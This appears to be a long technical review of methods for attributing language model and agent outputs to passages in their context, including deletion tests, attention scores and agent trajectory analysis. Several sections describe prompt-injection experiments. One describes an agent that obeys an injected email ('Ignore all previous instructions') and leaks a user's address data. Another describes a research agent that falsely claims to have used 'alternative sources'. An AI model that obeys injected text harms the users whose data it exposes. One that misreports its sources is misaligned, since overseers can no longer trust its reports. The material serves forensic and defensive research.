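In the last row, even exact Shapley values give B a score of zero. The group with P and A is enough for the payment, and without that group there is no policy, so adding B never changes the outcome. The search can discard B and then divide the credit equally between P and A. An investigator would conclude that the account number came from A, although B could equally have supplied it. If A had been a few pages further from the policy, B would have received a positive score.

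Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if *K* is at least the number of such passages and either the output requires all of them or any one of them is enough. These two cases are the first two rows of the table. A real call may well combine them, for example if it requires one policy and any one of several copies of a number.

Liaw and colleagues avoid this risk by estimating every leave-one-out score without discarding anything. They prove that, for functions as smooth as their method requires, no method with the same kind of access could use fundamentally fewer evaluations. But their experiment used only 12 passages and a 1B model, and they acknowledge that computing the exact scores might have been faster at that size.

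### AttnTrace: reading attention instead of removing text

When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much of that token's information it mixes in. A single run produces these weights for every passage at once. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, from the same research group as TracLLM, turn them into attribution scores:

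1. Choose a random 40% of the passages and run the model on them, followed by the original output.
2. For each context token, average the attention it receives from the output tokens, over all layers and all attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights).
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest tokens. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest mostly add noise.
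4. Repeat this 30 times and average the scores.

The 30 samples add up to 12 full readings, or 1.2 million tokens in the 100,000-token example.

Sampling is necessary because passages compete for attention. If βⱼ measures how well token *j* matches what the model is looking for, its weight is

αⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βᵢ).

Attention weights add up to 1, so if *m* tokens match equally well, none can get more than 1/*m*. If five equally relevant passages received all the attention, each would get 0.2. A random 40% sample of a long context usually leaves out some of the five, so the average share of a passage that is in the sample rises to about 0.46. Repeated information therefore still lowers the score, but much less than it would without sampling.

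AttnTrace was run on the same tests as TracLLM, with the same model. On MuSiQue, 99% of the passages it listed contained planted text, and it took 22 seconds per case. The figures were 96% and 44 seconds on NarrativeQA, and 95% and 8 seconds on the false texts for HotpotQA. Averaging the attention over each passage took only about 2 seconds on MuSiQue, but just 77% of the passages listed that way contained planted text. When two planted texts had to work together, AttnTrace found about as much of them as TracLLM did, in about a sixteenth of the time or less.

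These times are short enough for an investigation, though probably too long for a check before every call. Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Plain attention averaging on a 30,000-token context used 74.8 GB with an 8B model. Sampling 40% of the context reduced that to 39.9 GB, but 40% of a 100,000-token context is 40,000 tokens, which is more than the full context in that test.

### Whether attention shows influence

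An attention weight describes how information moves between tokens at one point in the network. Later layers may not use that information, or may cancel it, so a high weight doesn't show that the passage changed the output. Like RoPE-LIME's scores, attention weights have no sign, so a policy against a payment can rank as high as the request for it.

Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments provide separate evidence that the scores identify causes. In the first, they removed the listed passages and ran the model again. With three planted instructions in each MuSiQue document, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer 77% of the time before the removal and 1% after. In the second, an attacker who knew the method optimised the wording of a planted text to produce the false answer while drawing as little of the model's attention as possible. The text still ranked first in every successful attack, but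 the test covered only 50 questions with ten clean documents each, and a better attack might exist.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. In the AttriBoT experiments, which had no planted instructions, summed attention weights for Llama 70B matched leave-one-out results less closely than the best approximations did. They did surprisingly well for Qwen 72B, scoring about 10 points higher than for Llama. Attention may therefore track the effects of removing text better in some models than in others, and an analyst would need to check this for the agent in question.

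Closed models' attention weights aren't available, so Wang and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to explain outputs from other companies' models. On MuSiQue, removing the five passages that Llama's attention ranked highest reduced the rate at which GPT-5 gave the planted answer from 60% to 0%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate fell from 59% to 3%. This is more direct evidence of transfer than AttriBoT's correlation, because the removal changed the closed models' outputs. But a passage that dictates the answer is likely to attract attention from almost any model.

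*Tokengeist* (2026) tests AttnTrace, ContextCite and three other methods on conversations that include tool calls, a setting closer to everyday agent work. It runs the attention-based methods with weights from both the model that wrote the conversation and a different model. Its answer key lists which earlier turns each passage draws on, including links through tool results. Matching that key would show that a method can trace where information came from, but the agent might still have made the same call without that information.

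## Deletion tests: how faithfulness is scored and why methods disagree

Comparing a method's attributions with an answer key tests whether it finds the passages a person would expect. Researchers usually check whether it finds the passages the model responded to by removing text in order of attribution score and measuring how the output changes. Nearly all the tests in this section use models that predict text or classify inputs, and none evaluates an explanation of a tool call.

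### Deletion and insertion curves

To plot a deletion curve, the analyst removes the top-scoring unit, then the top two, and so on, recording the probability of the original output each time. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early. An insertion curve starts from an empty context and adds units in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each take one point from these curves. If f is the probability of the output (or its logarithm), x is the full context and T is the set of the top *k* units, then

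comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone).

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the top units greatly weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, meaning that the top units are nearly enough to produce the prediction by themselves.

Suppose the payment agent always has the user's request, and the analyst scores four other units: a policy P, two documents A and B with the same account number, and an irrelevant newsletter N. With at least one document, the agent pays with probability 0.9 if it has the policy and 0.6 if it doesn't. With neither document, it never pays. Leave-one-out gives P a score of 0.3 and the rest 0. The Shapley values are 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.2 for P and 0 for N. If the analyst breaks ties alphabetically, the curves are as follows.

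| Units removed or added | Deletion, leave-one-out (P, A, B, N) | Deletion, Shapley (A, B, P, N) | Insertion, leave-one-out | Insertion, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After one removal, leave-one-out looks better, because deleting the policy causes some drop, while Shapley's first deletion, a single document, causes none. After two, Shapley looks better. The average drop over all the removals, a common summary, is 0.675 for Shapley and 0.6 for leave-one-out.

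Leave-one-out scores higher than Shapley on sufficiency, the reverse of their order on comprehensiveness. Leave-one-out's top two units, P and A, are enough for the full 0.9, while Shapley's top two, A and B, reach only 0.6. A list scores well on comprehensiveness if it contains every copy of the account number, and on sufficiency if it contains one copy of everything the payment needs. An investigator who wants to stop the payment needs the first kind of list, while one who wants a short explanation may prefer the second.

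The tie-break also happened to favor leave-one-out. If it had ranked the newsletter second, its average drop would have been 0.45, and its top two units would not have produced the payment.

### Circular tests and unfamiliar inputs

As in the ContextCite tests, no method can beat leave-one-out when the analyst deletes only one unit. More generally, a test that deletes text favours methods that compute their scores by deleting text. A method could even search for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness, which would guarantee it the top score. That result would be fair if the analyst only wanted to know which deletions do the most damage, but it would be weak evidence about anything else.

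The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of the words in a film review leaves a string such as "gorgeous seductive". If the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing information or the broken text. The problem would probably be worse with an agent. A sufficiency test that kept only the highest-scoring emails could drop the definition of the payment tool, which would make the call nearly impossible whichever emails remained.

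Soft-NS and Soft-NC are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that try to avoid such abrupt changes. They need scores between 0 and 1, and they randomly set parts of the token embeddings to zero. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding, and for Soft-NC it loses about 80%. The tests then measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance

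H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Both tests divide by the distance that results from zeroing the whole input. High values are good for both. Still, an ordinary model never sees partly zeroed embeddings in training either.

### The Noiser comparison

*Noiser* used these two tests to compare ten attribution methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its own method adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures how much the probability of the original next token falls. To set the noise level, it finds the most noise that can be added to each token without changing the prediction, then uses the smallest of these amounts for every token.

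There were three text-prediction tasks. In Known, the model completes a fact, such as the sport that LeBron James plays. In LongRA, an irrelevant sentence separates the answer from the word it depends on, so the model might have to produce "Tokyo" after an earlier mention of Japan. In WikiBio, the model continues an encyclopedia entry for ten tokens. The table gives averages over the six models. Each score is the sum of two log ratios, one per test, between the method's result and that of random scores, so a score of zero is no better than random.

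| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

LIME does far worse than SHAP on LongRA but matches it on WikiBio, so a ranking of methods from one task may not hold for another. The SHAP method tested here averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, unlike the Shapley sampling in earlier sections, so we can learn little from its result about Shapley values computed by removing text.

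Some of the LongRA numbers are probably wrong. Eight of the ten methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, even though the two models were tested on different numbers of examples (209 and 148). The most likely explanation is a copying error. Without the two Gemma models, occlusion averages 2.79 and integrated gradients 2.73, so the apparent gap between them nearly disappears. LIME's average rises to 0.80, still well below SHAP's 1.87.

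Even with an untuned noise level, Noiser scored 1.09 on Known, while the best of the nine older methods scored 0.59. This lead is hard to interpret because Noiser and the test both disturb embeddings, and that similarity may account for a good part of the difference.

The methods ranked differently on a second measure. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the top-scoring half of the words in each Known prompt and asked it to guess the completion. It guessed correctly 51% of the time with occlusion's words, 45% with Noiser's, 39% with LIME's and 20% with those from integrated gradients. But a different model had produced the original completions, so these results show that the words were informative, not that the original model had used them.

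### Averaging over replacements

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a single way to remove a token. It averages over every token *w* in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely *w* is given the rest of the prompt:

score = log p(response | prompt) − log Σ p(response | prompt with *w*) · p(*w* | rest of prompt).

The paper compares this score with LIME, occlusion, two gradient methods and ReAGent, which also substitutes plausible tokens, on six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. It measures deletion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the changes predicted from the scores and the changes that random perturbations cause. The new score was usually the best or close to it. However, the comparison used only seven prompts, and its deletion test replaced tokens, much as the method itself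 does.

One small experiment in the paper is more direct. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage". The second half of that word, "age", had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. Making that replacement turned the label into "Passentence", and the model then answered clearly. Changing the whole label to "Sentence" produced the same answer. The score correctly predicted the effect of an edit, though only in a single case.

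Duplicates would still be a problem. If an account number appears twice, each digit in one copy is almost fully predictable from the other, so nearly all the weight in the average goes to the original digit. That copy's score would then be close to zero, even if the model had taken the number from it.

### The same scores under different removals

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the verdict on an explanation depends on the removal operator. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

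retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input)).

They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-scoring tokens beat, so chance would give 50%.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with no text, so the two words retain 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over no text, or 79%. If words from other reviews fill the gaps instead, the probability is 0.61 and retention is 39%. The win rate for the same explanation falls from 92% to 68%.

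The experiments tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on classifying the sentiment of reviews, the topic of news stories and the logical relation between two sentences. The win rate was nearly the same under both operators for some combinations but not for others.

| Model, task and type of score | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical relation, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
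| Llama 3.2, logical relation, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical relation, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For attention scores, changing the operator moved the win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts but, for most models, lower ones on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves badly damaged text; agent contexts are even longer.

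Mask tokens had a much larger effect. On 100 short reviews with GPT-2, replacing the removed words with an "unknown" token instead of deleting them lowered attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9% and the gradient's from 52.8% to 22.0%, so attention did better than the gradient under deletion but worse under masking. Basu and Chakraborty regard GPT-2's outputs on masked text as degenerate and leave masks out of their main results for language models. The masked win rates are best read as evidence of a problem with masking rather than evidence that attention attributes poorly.

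Comparison with random sets matters as much as the choice of operator. Under deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, so a random choice of words would usually have done better. Gradient scores, which often rank function words at the start of a sentence highest, account for 14 of the 18. In a separate test on the steps of models' written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness, the measure that the ERASER benchmark made standard in 2020. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw measure was favourable. For Llama 70B on one set of questions, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost anything damaged the output, but the win rate was 19%.

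An analyst could make the same check on a tool call. Suppose deleting a long email lowers the log probability of a payment by 3. The analyst could then delete other text of similar length and compare the drops. A drop of 3 means little if deleting a random page of policy causes the same drop.

### How much text is left

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC. The attribution scores determine how much of the input is kept, so a method can look more faithful on Soft-NS just by giving every token a high score, which keeps more text.

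They demonstrated this on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing (blanks out one token's representation at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat all three methods in the table because they kept more than four times as much text.

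Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the power α that makes the average score equal a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.315. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order is unchanged, but the test now keeps half of the input. Repeating this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final result.

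Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral models on sentiment, yes-or-no questions and text generation. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Huang and Chan's own gradient method had the highest average on comprehensiveness, but on short film reviews, random scores beat all seven existing methods with both models. The methods generally showed an advantage over random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order or the models need a lot of surrounding text to do the task.

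These results also cast doubt on parts of the Noiser comparison, which used the uncorrected tests. On Known, integrated gradients scored worse than random on Soft-NS for five of the six models. A method that picked out the right few words could score worse than random simply because random scores kept more of the prompt. The paper does not report how much each method kept.

### What practitioners do when methods disagree

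Without a trusted test, people tend to compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work to understand models and explain them to customers and managers. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly.

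Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. In the payment example with the newsletter, leave-one-out ranks P first and A second, while Shapley ranks A first and B second. Feature agreement is 0.5 because only A is in both lists, and rank agreement is 0 because A's position differs.

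They applied such measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks for text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An auditor with two conflicting explanations of a payment could easily do the same.

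### Disagreement without error

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods define importance differently. They can differ in the value function, which specifies what it means for a feature to be absent. An interventional value function replaces the absent feature with reference content, regardless of the other features. A conditional value function averages over the absent feature's likely values, given the features that are present. The two agree only when the features are independent.

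The passages in an agent's context are rarely independent. Suppose document B quotes document A in full, and the agent reads the account number for a payment only from A. Under an interventional value function, adding B never changes the probability of the payment, so A gets 0.9 and B gets 0. Under a conditional value function, knowing B also reveals what A contains, so either document alone predicts the payment and each gets 0.45. Both results are correct, but the interventional scores are the relevant ones for auditing the agent's behaviour because they describe what the agent responded to. The conditional scores describe which documents carry the information that predicts its action.

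Different definitions don't explain every disagreement, though. Two runs of the same method with different random samples use the same definition, so any difference between them is noise. Some methods also have biases unrelated to how the model uses the text.

### Preferences for words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences using tasks with nothing to learn. In one, each input was a random string of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, ten times each and recorded which position had the top score. Since no position carried information, an unbiased method's top scores should be spread evenly over all 20.

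On a 0-to-1 scale of distance from an even spread, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they put much more weight on the start of the input. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, and LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. Some of the bias could come from the trained models, but the methods gave different results on the same models, so at least part of it must come from the methods.

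Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the problem. On the one artificial dataset for which Kamp and colleagues report them, both scores were close to zero for every method, because the models' outputs hardly depended on the text. The same would happen if an agent made a tool call regardless of its context. Every ranking would score equally badly on comprehensiveness and equally well on sufficiency, so an investigator who looked only at sufficiency might accept a meaningless ranking.

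They also tested a real task, detecting causal statements. Each input contained three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of each set. If a method's scores depended only on content, the top score would fall on each position equally often. With BERT, the top score fell slightly more often on the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements.

In the artificial tasks, the method that differed most from the others in its choice of positions was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. That is some reason to distrust an outlier, but agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right, because they can make the same error. For example, leave-one-out, plain gradients and gradient times input all gave the two documents in the original payment example a score of zero.

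### What the impossibility theorem says

Integrated gradients and SHAP are considered reliable partly because they satisfy formal properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these properties limit what a user can learn from the scores. The first, completeness, requires the scores to sum to the model's output for the input minus its output at the baseline, or minus its average output if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. The second, a form of linearity, applies when f(x) is a sum of functions of one feature each. It requires the score of feature *j* to equal the score it would get from its own function alone.

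The theorem concerns telling apart any two ways a model might behave when feature *j* changes within a small range around its actual value, such as its output rising or falling with the feature. No rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method can guarantee better performance than random guessing at this task. The result holds if the baseline gives some weight to values outside that range and the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of reasonably sized neural networks does.

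The case of a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.5. One model's output might rise steadily as the input goes from 0 to 1 and beyond, while another's rises to 0.7 at input 0.8 and is falling by input 1. Completeness forces the score to be 0.5 for both, so any rule that uses only the score must output "falling" with the same probability *h* for both. The rule is right about the falling model with probability *h* and about the rising model with probability 1 − *h*. These add up to 1, as they would for a random guess.

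A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the results.

This result concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not make every attribution wrong. For example, the scores do identify the behaviour of linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem is not limited to contrived functions.

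The theorem applies less directly to deletions. A context unit that is either present or absent has only two values, and the paper's extension to discrete inputs requires more than a few values. With a single unit and an empty baseline, completeness gives the exact effect of deleting that unit. The theorem is more relevant to changes in content. For example, if an agent paid an invoice for $9,500, a high score for the amount does not show whether it would still have paid if the amount had been $10,500.

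The theorem would hold even if every complete and linear method gave identical scores, so it does not establish Sarpong and Commey's claim that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models rely on different features. The result matters most to someone who wants one ranking to describe all the models that fit the data. An auditor of a deployed agent has one particular model to explain, so it matters less that other models would have ranked the documents differently.

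Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then query the model many times to find out. To learn whether an agent would have paid without a certain email, the analyst can remove the email and replay the step. The analyst still has to choose a removal operator and should try at least two, such as deleting the email and replacing it with an unrelated one of similar length. If the payment disappears only under deletion, the gap in the conversation may have stopped it rather than the loss of the email's content.

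## Eight agent trajectories: attribution compared with human judgement

Qian and colleagues explain an agent's actions and compare the explanations with human judgement. The agent runs on Llama-3.1-70B, and they compute the attribution scores on the same model, so they don't need a proxy. Their method first looks for the step in the agent's history that made an action likely, then for the sentences in that step that mattered most.

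### Revealing the history step by step

The analyst divides the history into components C₁, C₂, … in order of time, each containing one observation or one action. The final action *a* stays fixed. The analyst gives the model the first component and records the log probability of *a*, then does the same with the first two, and so on:

ψᵢ = log p(*a* | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The score of a component is its gain, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

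An advantage over deletion is that the model never receives a conversation with a gap in the middle. The method also takes little compute. Each shortened history is the beginning of the next, so a server with prefix caching processes the history once and the action once per component. For a 100,000-token context with 500 components and a 50-token call, the server processes about 125,000 tokens, compared with 25 million for leave-one-out with caching.

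In the payment example, using plain probabilities again, the gains are as follows.

| Revealed so far | Probability of the call | Gain of the latest component |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| U (request) | 0 | 0 |
| U, A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| U, A, B | 0.9 | 0 |

Document A gets all the credit. If B had arrived before A, B would have scored 0.9 and A would have scored 0, although the documents are interchangeable. Each result is one row of the earlier table of six orders, and the Shapley value averages all six rows. The gains add up to 0.9 in any order, so checking the total would not reveal that the scores depend on the order.

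The first document to arrive gets the credit when either of two is enough to trigger the payment, but the last gets it when the payment needs both, such as an account number and a manager's approval. An auditor who treated gains as shares of responsibility might blame the approval for one payment and the account number for another, only because the emails arrived in a different order.

The gains are safer to read as a timeline of when the payment became likely. They don't show which document the model relied on for the call, because by then the context contained both documents and the model could have copied the number from either.

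Sometimes an auditor wants to credit the first source. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) shows that averaging only over orders in which causes precede their effects shifts credit towards root causes, while averaging over the reverse orders shifts it towards immediate causes. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) gives the example of two identical variables, one a causal ancestor of the other, where an analyst might want the ancestor to get all the credit.

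If document B is a reply that quotes A, giving A the full 0.9 traces the number to its origin. But if two offices sent the documents independently, their order is a coincidence, and naming only A would wrongly imply that blocking A would have prevented the payment. Also computing leave-one-out can reveal this error. If a component has a high gain but removing it from the full history has almost no effect, something later in the history can probably replace it.

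### Scoring sentences by drop and hold

In the second stage, the analyst splits a high-scoring component into sentences and ignores everything that came after it. If H is the history up to and including that component, each sentence *s* gets two scores:

drop(*s*) = log p(*a* | H) − log p(*a* | H without *s*)

hold(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | H)

Drop is leave-one-out on the shortened history. Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. Both measures come from *SelfCite* (2025), which uses them to reward a language model for citing the right sentences. Qian and colleagues add them together, so log p(*a* | H) cancels:

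score(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | H without *s*)

Suppose an email gives an account number twice, and the probability of the payment is 0.9 with the full history. With some invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy of the number | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
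| Instruction to pay | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 4.6 | −6.9 | −2.3 |
| Greeting | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0 | −6.9 | −6.9 |

Leave-one-out gives the copies and the greeting the same score, while drop-and-hold ranks the copies higher. Only the ranking matters here, since all the scores are negative.

However, the formula for hold keeps only the sentence, so it also removes the request, the system prompt and the tool definitions. Sentences that share words with the action will tend to score high, because models readily repeat text from their context, while a policy that permits a payment without mentioning its details will tend to score low. People looking for the evidence behind an action may also favour sentences that share its wording, so hold could improve agreement with people without making the scores more faithful.

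### An injected email and a spending adviser

In one trajectory, a personal assistant has access to private emails and account details, and the user asks for the latest email about a project. The email tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outside recipient, and the agent sends it. The revealing method identified the tool result containing the email as the decisive step. In that result, the passage beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" scored far higher than the surrounding text.

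This attribution is probably correct. The user had asked the agent only to read an email, and the injected text requested exactly what the agent then did. Order is unlikely to matter much, because there was only one obvious source. But the top-scoring passage combines a command to disregard earlier instructions with a request to retrieve data, and the agent might have followed the request without the command.

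The second trajectory is harder to judge. A family financial assistant starts with a strong preference for frugality. The user reports that an expensive gaming laptop has unexpectedly saved money and brought in extra income. Later, the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, and the agent recommends buying it.

The method gave a high score to the report about the laptop. The highest-scoring sentence in that report was about how the laptop's performance "helped me earn $800", and the second highest was about how buying high-quality tools can save money. The agent's next response, which drew on the same experience, also scored high. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent generalised too broadly from a single success.

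They may be right, but the order of events weakens the evidence. The analyst reveals the laptop report before the conversation mentions the chair, so the gain measures how much the report raises the probability of advice about a chair when no one has asked about one. The sentence scores stop at the same point and have the same limitation. If the report mattered because it changed how the agent answered the later question, their joint effect would be attributed to the question.

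Part of the report's gain might instead come from similar wording, since a passage about tools that pay for themselves makes another such passage more likely. The log scale would exaggerate this effect, because the advice is still very unlikely at that point.

In another trajectory, a research assistant agent failed to find a report but wrote a training manual about it, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The attribution method scored the user's prompt highest, and that prompt had described the report's findings. This gave an auditor a reason to doubt the agent's claim about its sources.

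A fourth agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a question from the GAIA benchmark after a search result listed an article labelled "BELARUSIAN". That result scored highest, but sentences where the agent said it had not found the answer also scored fairly high. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was partly aware of the uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that an agent is more likely to guess when its searches have failed.

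### Agreement with five annotators

To compare methods of scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. They kept only the sentences that all five had marked. Hit@k is the share of tested components for which at least one of the *k* top-scoring sentences is among those they kept.

| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
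| Drop-and-hold | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ContextCite | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency (completed cases only) | 0.023, as printed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sample was very small. The appendix lists eight trajectories, seven of which Qian and colleagues designed themselves, although the main text mentions nine. The scores of the first three methods are all multiples of 1/16, which would fit two components from each of eight trajectories. In that case, drop-and-hold ranked a marked sentence first for 15 of the 16 components, and the other two methods each did so for 13. If drop-and-hold and leave-one-out differed on only two components, there would be a 50% chance that one of them would win both by luck.

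Gradient saliency ran out of memory on long cases, so its scores cover only those it completed. Its Hit@1 is probably a misprint, because it is below 0.0625, the lowest possible nonzero score with 16 or fewer tests. It would also be odd for a method to rank a marked sentence in its top three every time but almost never first. The correct score could be 0.923, or 12 out of 13, but that is a guess.

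Hit@k is also lenient, and the comparison includes no random baseline. If a component has ten sentences and the annotators all marked the same three, a random ranking puts a marked sentence first 30% of the time, at least one in the top three 71% of the time, and at least one in the top five 92% of the time.

Hit@k also does not test the revealing stage, which chooses the components beforehand. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 1,349 trajectories. It ranked the annotated cause first 37% of the time, compared with 54% for leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues report even lower figures with three small models.

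### When the annotators are right about the model

Agreement with annotators shows that an attribution is plausible by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. It is evidence that the attribution is faithful only if the annotators are right about what the model responded to.

The annotators probably identified the right source in some of these trajectories. One agent reads a memo and reports that the new combination of a safe is 7-2-9-4. The model could hardly have guessed the combination, so a person who finds the only sentence containing it has found its source. The financial adviser's case is less clear. The model might have recommended the chair just because the user seemed to want it, and the annotators couldn't tell from the transcript what it would have said without the laptop story.

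People can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read the written reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 target sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. They were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

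That test may understate how well people can identify sources. In one example, the target sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. Both an earlier sentence and the original problem contain this distance, so removing the earlier sentence does not change the target. The answer scored as correct was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A participant who picked the sentence with the distance could have been right about where the model got the number but would still have been marked wrong. Like leave-one-out, the test removes one sentence at a time, so it can miss a source when the same information appears elsewhere.

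*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that, across six text classification datasets, the words people marked as reasons did not always score well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and that the results varied greatly between models. Annotators reading an agent's transcript would probably mark the same sentences whichever model produced it, even if two models took the same action for different reasons.

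Requiring all five annotators to agree also favours obvious sentences. If each has an independent 80% chance of marking a relevant sentence, all five will mark it only 33% of the time. A method that correctly identified a subtler influence would get no credit for it if even one annotator had missed it.

### Rerunning the agent without the sentence

The drop scores provide some direct evidence about the model because they measure the effect of a deletion, but only on a fixed action after a shortened history. To test whether the agent would have acted differently, the analyst could delete the top-scoring sentence, replay the agent from that point many times, and count how often the action recurs.

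For comparison, the analyst would also need to rerun the agent with nothing deleted and with a different sentence of similar length deleted. If the agent leaked the address in 18 of 20 unaltered reruns but in only 3 of 20 without the injected passage, the 95% confidence intervals for the leak rates would be about 70–97% and 5–36%. That would be strong evidence that the passage mattered, provided that deleting the other sentence had little effect.

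The agent must also regenerate everything after the deleted sentence, because later text may repeat its content, as the financial adviser's response repeats the laptop story.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for such experiments and demonstrates it with simulated tools. Shah warns that rerunning an agent from an early step also lets every later decision change by chance, which can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. Comparing the results with unaltered reruns from the same point helps, because their later decisions vary too.

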